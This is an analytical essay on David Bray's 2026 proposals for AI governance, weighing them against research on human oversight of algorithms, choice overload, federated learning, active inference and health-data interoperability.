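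Bray did not discuss such a case at the hearing, but his other work suggests a reply. In *Democratization of Danger*, a 2026 article for OODA Loop, Bray and Jonas compare today's technologies with dynamite. When explosives became widely available in the early twentieth century, they write, free societies regulated the ingredients and got better at investigating attacks, without turning into police states. Bray and Jonas favor detecting harmful uses of technology instead of trying to restrict knowledge. For agents, that could mean better monitoring of networks and reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Together with the right to sue, these measures would cover harms in any sector without requiring Congress to predict what the next generation of AI will be like.

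This is a good reply to proposals to license all AI development, because most AI development has nothing to do with break-ins. It also suits a technology that changes quickly, because a court can apply negligence law to an agent that no legislator imagined.

But the history of dynamite supports more regulation than Bray's rule about applications would allow. Controls on ingredients take effect before anyone builds a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI would be rules on developing and testing the most capable models. Bray and Jonas also argue that knowledge alone is not enough to cause sophisticated harm, just as reading how to transplant a liver doesn't enable a person to perform the operation. This argument is less reassuring about an agent that can break into a computer system by itself than about a chatbot that only gives instructions.

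In *Our AI Industry Must Do Better*, his OODA Loop essay on the testimony, Bray makes another comparison that supports the same view. He writes that carmakers improved safety sometimes voluntarily and sometimes because of regulation, and that AI companies can likewise act before the law compels them. Since 1966, however, the federal government has set safety standards for the design of new cars, which apply regardless of the buyer's profession, while states have kept most of the rules for drivers.

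Bray could accept a middle course without giving up much. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. A federal duty to report serious incidents would be a modest start. Frazier favored disclosure by developers, and Representative Kevin Kiley, a Republican critic of California's regulators, saw merit in incident reporting. The duty would have to apply to developers regardless of the sector in which their agents are used, so Bray would need to accept at least one law about the technology itself.

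## Human agency and the duties of companies, governments and communities

Sector laws and incident reports can limit the harm AI does. In his 2026 essays for the National Academy of Public Administration, Bray argues that AI should also widen the choices people can really make. The essays deal mainly with government. He makes most of his demands on companies in articles for OODA Loop that include his Stimson biography.

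### The human agency paradox

In *The Human Agency Paradox*, Bray gives five reasons why Americans feel less in control even though they have more technological options:

- Choice overload: platforms compete for attention with more streaming services, news sources and posts than anyone can weigh, and algorithms that users don't understand decide what they see.
- Unequal knowledge: organizations hold detailed data about people, who can see little of what happens to it.
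- Automation that replaces human judgment and leaves people with no way to reach a person when something goes wrong.
- Opacity: algorithms make decisions about credit, jobs, healthcare and public services that even their creators can't fully explain.
- A preference for efficiency: a system can process cases quickly and still leave people feeling powerless.

Only choice overload really fits the paradox. When an opaque system rejects someone's benefits claim, that person does not have too many options and needs an explanation and a way to appeal.

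Research on choice overload gives mixed results. In a well-known experiment from 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered jam tastings in a grocery store. Of the shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman concluded in 2015 that extra options do the most harm when they are hard to compare or when people don't know what they want. Both conditions often apply when people choose a health insurance plan.

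Bray cites no survey as evidence for the loss of control, and the trend may be older than the technologies he blames. Twenge, Zhang and Im (2004) found that between 1960 and 2002, American college students increasingly believed that outside forces controlled their lives. The finding covers only students, but the change came before smartphones and social media, so they cannot explain it.

### Networked agency

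Bray proposes networked agency, the idea that individual freedom and ties to a community support each other. He takes it from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are fully human only together. People need independence to make choices that suit their circumstances, and others for support, meaning and the power to act collectively.

The third essay, *Leading Positive Change*, is mostly advice for people trying to reform institutions. Bray divides agency into protection, the ability to provide value, and purpose. He writes that people who lack agency over their own protection become tribal and focused on grievances, and that people hoard resources when they cannot contribute. He offers no research to support these claims.

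Freedom and community can also conflict. A person who gives DNA data to an AI health service also reveals genetic information about siblings who never agreed to share it. A town may vote for street sensors that some residents oppose. Bray calls the two values complementary but gives no rule for deciding such cases.

### Human review of government decisions

In *From Principles to Practice*, Bray asks cities that use AI for permits or benefits to always include human review. The AI may flag applications, but trained staff make the final decision, and citizens can speak to someone able to consider their circumstances and explain the outcome. Federal agencies would set standards that favor using AI to help staff rather than replace them.

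Human reviewers often fail to catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence makes faulty systems seem acceptable. Language models may make oversight harder. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers that leave out uncertainty can give users false confidence.

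Other studies are more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Reviewers probably do best when they have other information about a case, and the time and authority to use it. Bray would give them training and the final decision, but he does not discuss caseloads.

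Britain's Post Office scandal shows the harm that misplaced trust in software can do. Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, recalled it in *When AI Goes Off the Rails*, a 2025 CXOTalk interview with him and Bray. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. Investigators, lawyers and courts all had a chance to doubt the software, but many innocent people still went to prison.

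In the same interview, Bray proposed that companies treat AI like an insider threat, the risk that an employee will do damage by accident or on purpose. A company would learn what normal activity looks like and investigate anything unusual. A benefits office could use the same method to spot a sudden jump in total refusals, even if reviewers had approved each refusal. However, an error present from the first day would look normal.

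### Human review as AI improves

Bray's case for human review depends partly on his low opinion of what AI can do. He wants AI to handle routine analysis while people supply context, creativity and critical thinking. In the first two essays, he writes that "true artificial intelligence remains elusive" but does not define the term. On CXOTalk, he said that generative models match patterns and do not reason.

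This view has not held up well. In March 2026, the month before the first essay, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. In December, Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI still makes strange mistakes, but creativity and critical thinking no longer clearly separate its work from people's.

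Human review therefore needs a justification that would hold even if AI were more accurate. Bray's idea of agency provides one, because a person who loses a benefit can question an official, and voters can hold that official's superiors responsible. On this view, agencies should assign more of their reviewers to appeals and fewer to rechecking routine cases. The experiments on mixed teams suggest that human corrections in routine cases may make a good system worse.

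### The right to analog and empowerment metrics

Bray wants states to adopt a "right to analog", a guarantee that people can complete any government business without using the internet or AI. Offices and phone lines would need enough staff to be real alternatives to a website. The added options should not cause choice overload, because three ways of getting the same service are easy to compare.

It is less clear what counts as avoiding AI. A clerk might type a paper form into a system that uses AI to score claims for fraud. If the right to avoid AI covers only how people apply, it helps someone without broadband but not someone who objects to the scoring. If it covers the whole decision, agencies must run a second, fully human process, which would cost more and might treat similar claims differently.

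Bray also wants federal agencies to measure empowerment and give it the same weight as efficiency. He suggests asking whether citizens feel they have meaningful control and whether they can appeal effectively when things go wrong. The answers could differ, because people may feel heard by a courteous clerk who cannot change the decision. Agencies could check what citizens report against measures such as how long it takes to reach a person and how often reviewers catch errors that testers have planted in the files.

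It would be hard to weigh the measures equally when they conflict. A faster benefits system might offer fewer chances to talk to staff. But a claimant who can't pay the rent may gain more control from quick payment than from a conversation.

### State review boards and local councils

Communities would have a say through state AI review boards with broad public membership. Bray gives the boards four questions to ask about a proposed system:

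- Does it enhance or diminish citizens' agency?
- Is it transparent?
- Does it offer meaningful recourse?
- Does it preserve options that are not digital?

The list does not include accuracy. A system could satisfy the board on every point and still wrongly reject thousands of people, who would then have to use the recourse it offers. Green's 2022 article suggests a stricter review, in which an agency must present evidence that its human oversight works and win public approval before using the algorithm.

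At the local level, technology advisory councils would bring together companies, academics, community advocates and public servants to work on particular problems. In *The Stoic Path to Actual AI Safety*, Bray argues for local involvement by pointing to past failures of foreign aid. In 1971, he writes, Norway set aside $22 million for a fish processing plant on Lake Turkana in Kenya, to provide jobs for nomads who had no interest in fishing. The plant closed after a few days.

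Bray does not say whether a board or council could block a system or demand information about it. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018, and some members complained that the city would not tell them enough about the systems it used. Companies that sit on local councils may hope to sell to the city, so Bray's plan would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

### Bray's demands on AI companies

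In *Our AI Industry Must Do Better*, his OODA Loop essay on the testimony, Bray asks companies to let customers run AI on their own equipment, respect people's choices about their data and make their products work together. He bases his case for privacy on Justice Louis Brandeis's right to be left alone. He predicts that companies without local options will lose customers, but he gives no market figures, and companies that sell cloud subscriptions have a reason to resist offering them.

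More choice about data could also bring back the overload Bray complains of. If every AI service asks for permission separately, many people will click through the requests as they do with cookie notices, and the default setting would then matter most. Bray says operating systems and devices should not force the choice on people, but he does not say whether data should stay private until a person agrees to share it.

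In the *Stoic Path* article, published in June 2026, Bray asks the largest companies to spend 1% of revenue on present safety problems such as misuse and bias. He also asks them to rely less on filters that check a model's finished answers. He prefers guardrails that act before the model computes an answer. Companies already do some of this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found ways around that training too.

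Bray also wants users to define these guardrails themselves. That would suit a family or a hospital with its own standards, but limits that protect other people cannot be left to users, because a person who wanted help with a weapon would choose none.

Bray offers these steps as an alternative to an international pause in AI development, which he considers nearly impossible. He points to the Hague Convention of 1899, after which European nations secretly researched poison gas and then used it in the First World War. The declaration on gas banned the use of certain projectiles but did not ban research, so it is weak evidence that a pause would fail. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, is a more hopeful precedent. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

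Bray urges individuals to support companies that make local AI possible, and names Apple, OpenTeams and Howso. His biography below the article mentions work for "under the radar" technology ventures without naming them, so readers cannot tell whether he has a stake in any company he recommends.

In his third essay, Bray says that organizations adopting AI should also invest in training that helps workers use it without giving up their own judgment. On CXOTalk, he predicted that some new employees will receive their tasks from an AI system and asked, without answering, what they could do if a task made no sense. They would at least need a human manager who could cancel the task.

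### Licensing data through federated learning

Under the licensing scheme that Bray described to the House Judiciary Committee subcommittee, the parties would record each transaction, and a musician would receive money or some other benefit for letting an AI learn from recordings. Federated learning would work like this:

1. The developer sends the musician a copy of its current model.
2. The musician's computer trains the copy on the recordings. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
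3. The computer sends the new weights to the developer and keeps the recordings.
4. The developer averages the weights from all participants and sends out the improved model for another round.

In the standard method, which Google researchers published in 2017, the new weights are w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ stands for participant k's weights, nₖ for that participant's number of training examples, and n for the total number of examples. A musician with 300 recordings in a pool of 10,000 would contribute 3% of the average. The method does not include payment or a record of the transaction, so a licensing scheme would have to add both.

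Patients could license their medical records in a similar way, although the hospital would usually do the training because it holds the records. Dayan and colleagues (2021) used federated learning at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The shared model did better on average than models trained at a single site. The study is good evidence that hospitals can cooperate this way, but Bray also wants individuals to negotiate their own terms.

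The updates can leak data. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images from gradients, the adjustments a model calculates as it learns. A developer can reduce this risk by using encryption to combine the updates, so that it sees only the total. It can also add random noise, a technique called differential privacy, which Bray recommends in the OODA Loop essay. Both protections make it harder to pay people for what they contribute, because encryption hides each person's share and differential privacy limits how much difference any one person's data can make.

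An individual musician also has little bargaining power. One artist's refusal barely affects a model trained on a million songs, and a developer that has already copied the songs from the internet may see no reason to pay. Musicians could do better by bargaining together, as songwriters do when they license performances through ASCAP or BMI. This would be a practical use of networked agency, though Bray does not make the connection.

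The musician also cannot easily check what happens next. A transaction record can show that training took place, but not whether the developer later copied the model into another product. If the musician withdraws consent, deleting the recordings does not remove what the model learned from them. The finished model might also produce songs in the musician's style, even though the recordings never left the musician's home.

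Bray said that this kind of licensing had been possible for more than five or six years. If so, the main obstacles are probably commercial and legal, and better software alone will not remove them.

### Active inference and open-weight models

Bray is optimistic about active inference, the method behind his claim to Congress that newer models need less data and energy. An active inference system models its surroundings as probabilities and revises them as it observes more. It chooses actions that should achieve its goals or reduce its uncertainty. For example, a delivery robot that lacks information about whether a corridor is blocked might inspect it before planning a route. Bray also said that people could one day use readable rules to restrict what AI does for them.

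On CXOTalk, Bray described new standards from IEEE, an engineering organization, for writing machine-readable limits in space and time. A city might use them to keep drones away from a school during the day. The drones would still need sensors and controls good enough to stay within those limits.

The evidence for active inference comes mainly from small tests. In 2025, Heins and colleagues presented AXIOM, a system based partly on active inference that learned ten simple games in 10,000 steps each. It matched or beat two leading deep-learning methods. Many of the researchers worked for VERSES, a company that develops active inference products, and the team designed the games itself. The result supports Bray's point about learning from less data, but it doesn't show that the method could handle a benefits claim.

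In the *Stoic Path* article, Bray also values active inference and related methods because they give repeatable answers. Repeatability would make a decision easier to audit, but a system built on a wrong assumption will repeat the same mistake.

Open-weight models are already widely used. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without sending data to the developer. Bray told Congress that such models can turn a complicated Veterans Affairs form into a conversation and speed up access to care. He gave no figures, but current models can easily help with a form.

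Running the strongest models at home is harder. Bray notes in the OODA Loop essay that an iPhone 17 may have more computing power than a Cray-3 supercomputer of 1993, but memory is the tighter limit. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The iPhone 17 has 8 gigabytes of memory, so for now a model that runs on a phone must be much smaller.

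Bray advised CXOTalk's audience against using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, because it sends information overseas. The warning is fair for DeepSeek's app and online service, but a person who runs the published weights offline sends nothing to China. The distinction matters because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A drawback of open weights is that the developer cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

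### Health data as a model for interoperability

Bray wants AI systems in each field to be able to share data, following the example of Health Level Seven (HL7), a nonprofit that publishes standards for exchanging medical information. HL7's current standard, FHIR, defines how to represent items such as prescriptions and test results so that different programs can read them. Bray told the House Judiciary subcommittee that the United States encouraged HL7's work as electronic health records spread in the 2000s and should do something similar for AI in health.

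HL7's history supports voluntary action less than Bray suggests. Hospitals and software companies applied its older standards differently, and some had commercial reasons to keep records from moving to a competitor. Congress prohibited "information blocking" in 2016, and federal rules later required certified record systems to support FHIR. AI companies might likewise need legal pressure before they make it easy for customers to leave.

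A common format would let a hospital change AI suppliers without rebuilding its records. It would not make the suppliers' products equally good, since two systems could read the same test result and recommend different drugs. The hospital would still have to test each system.
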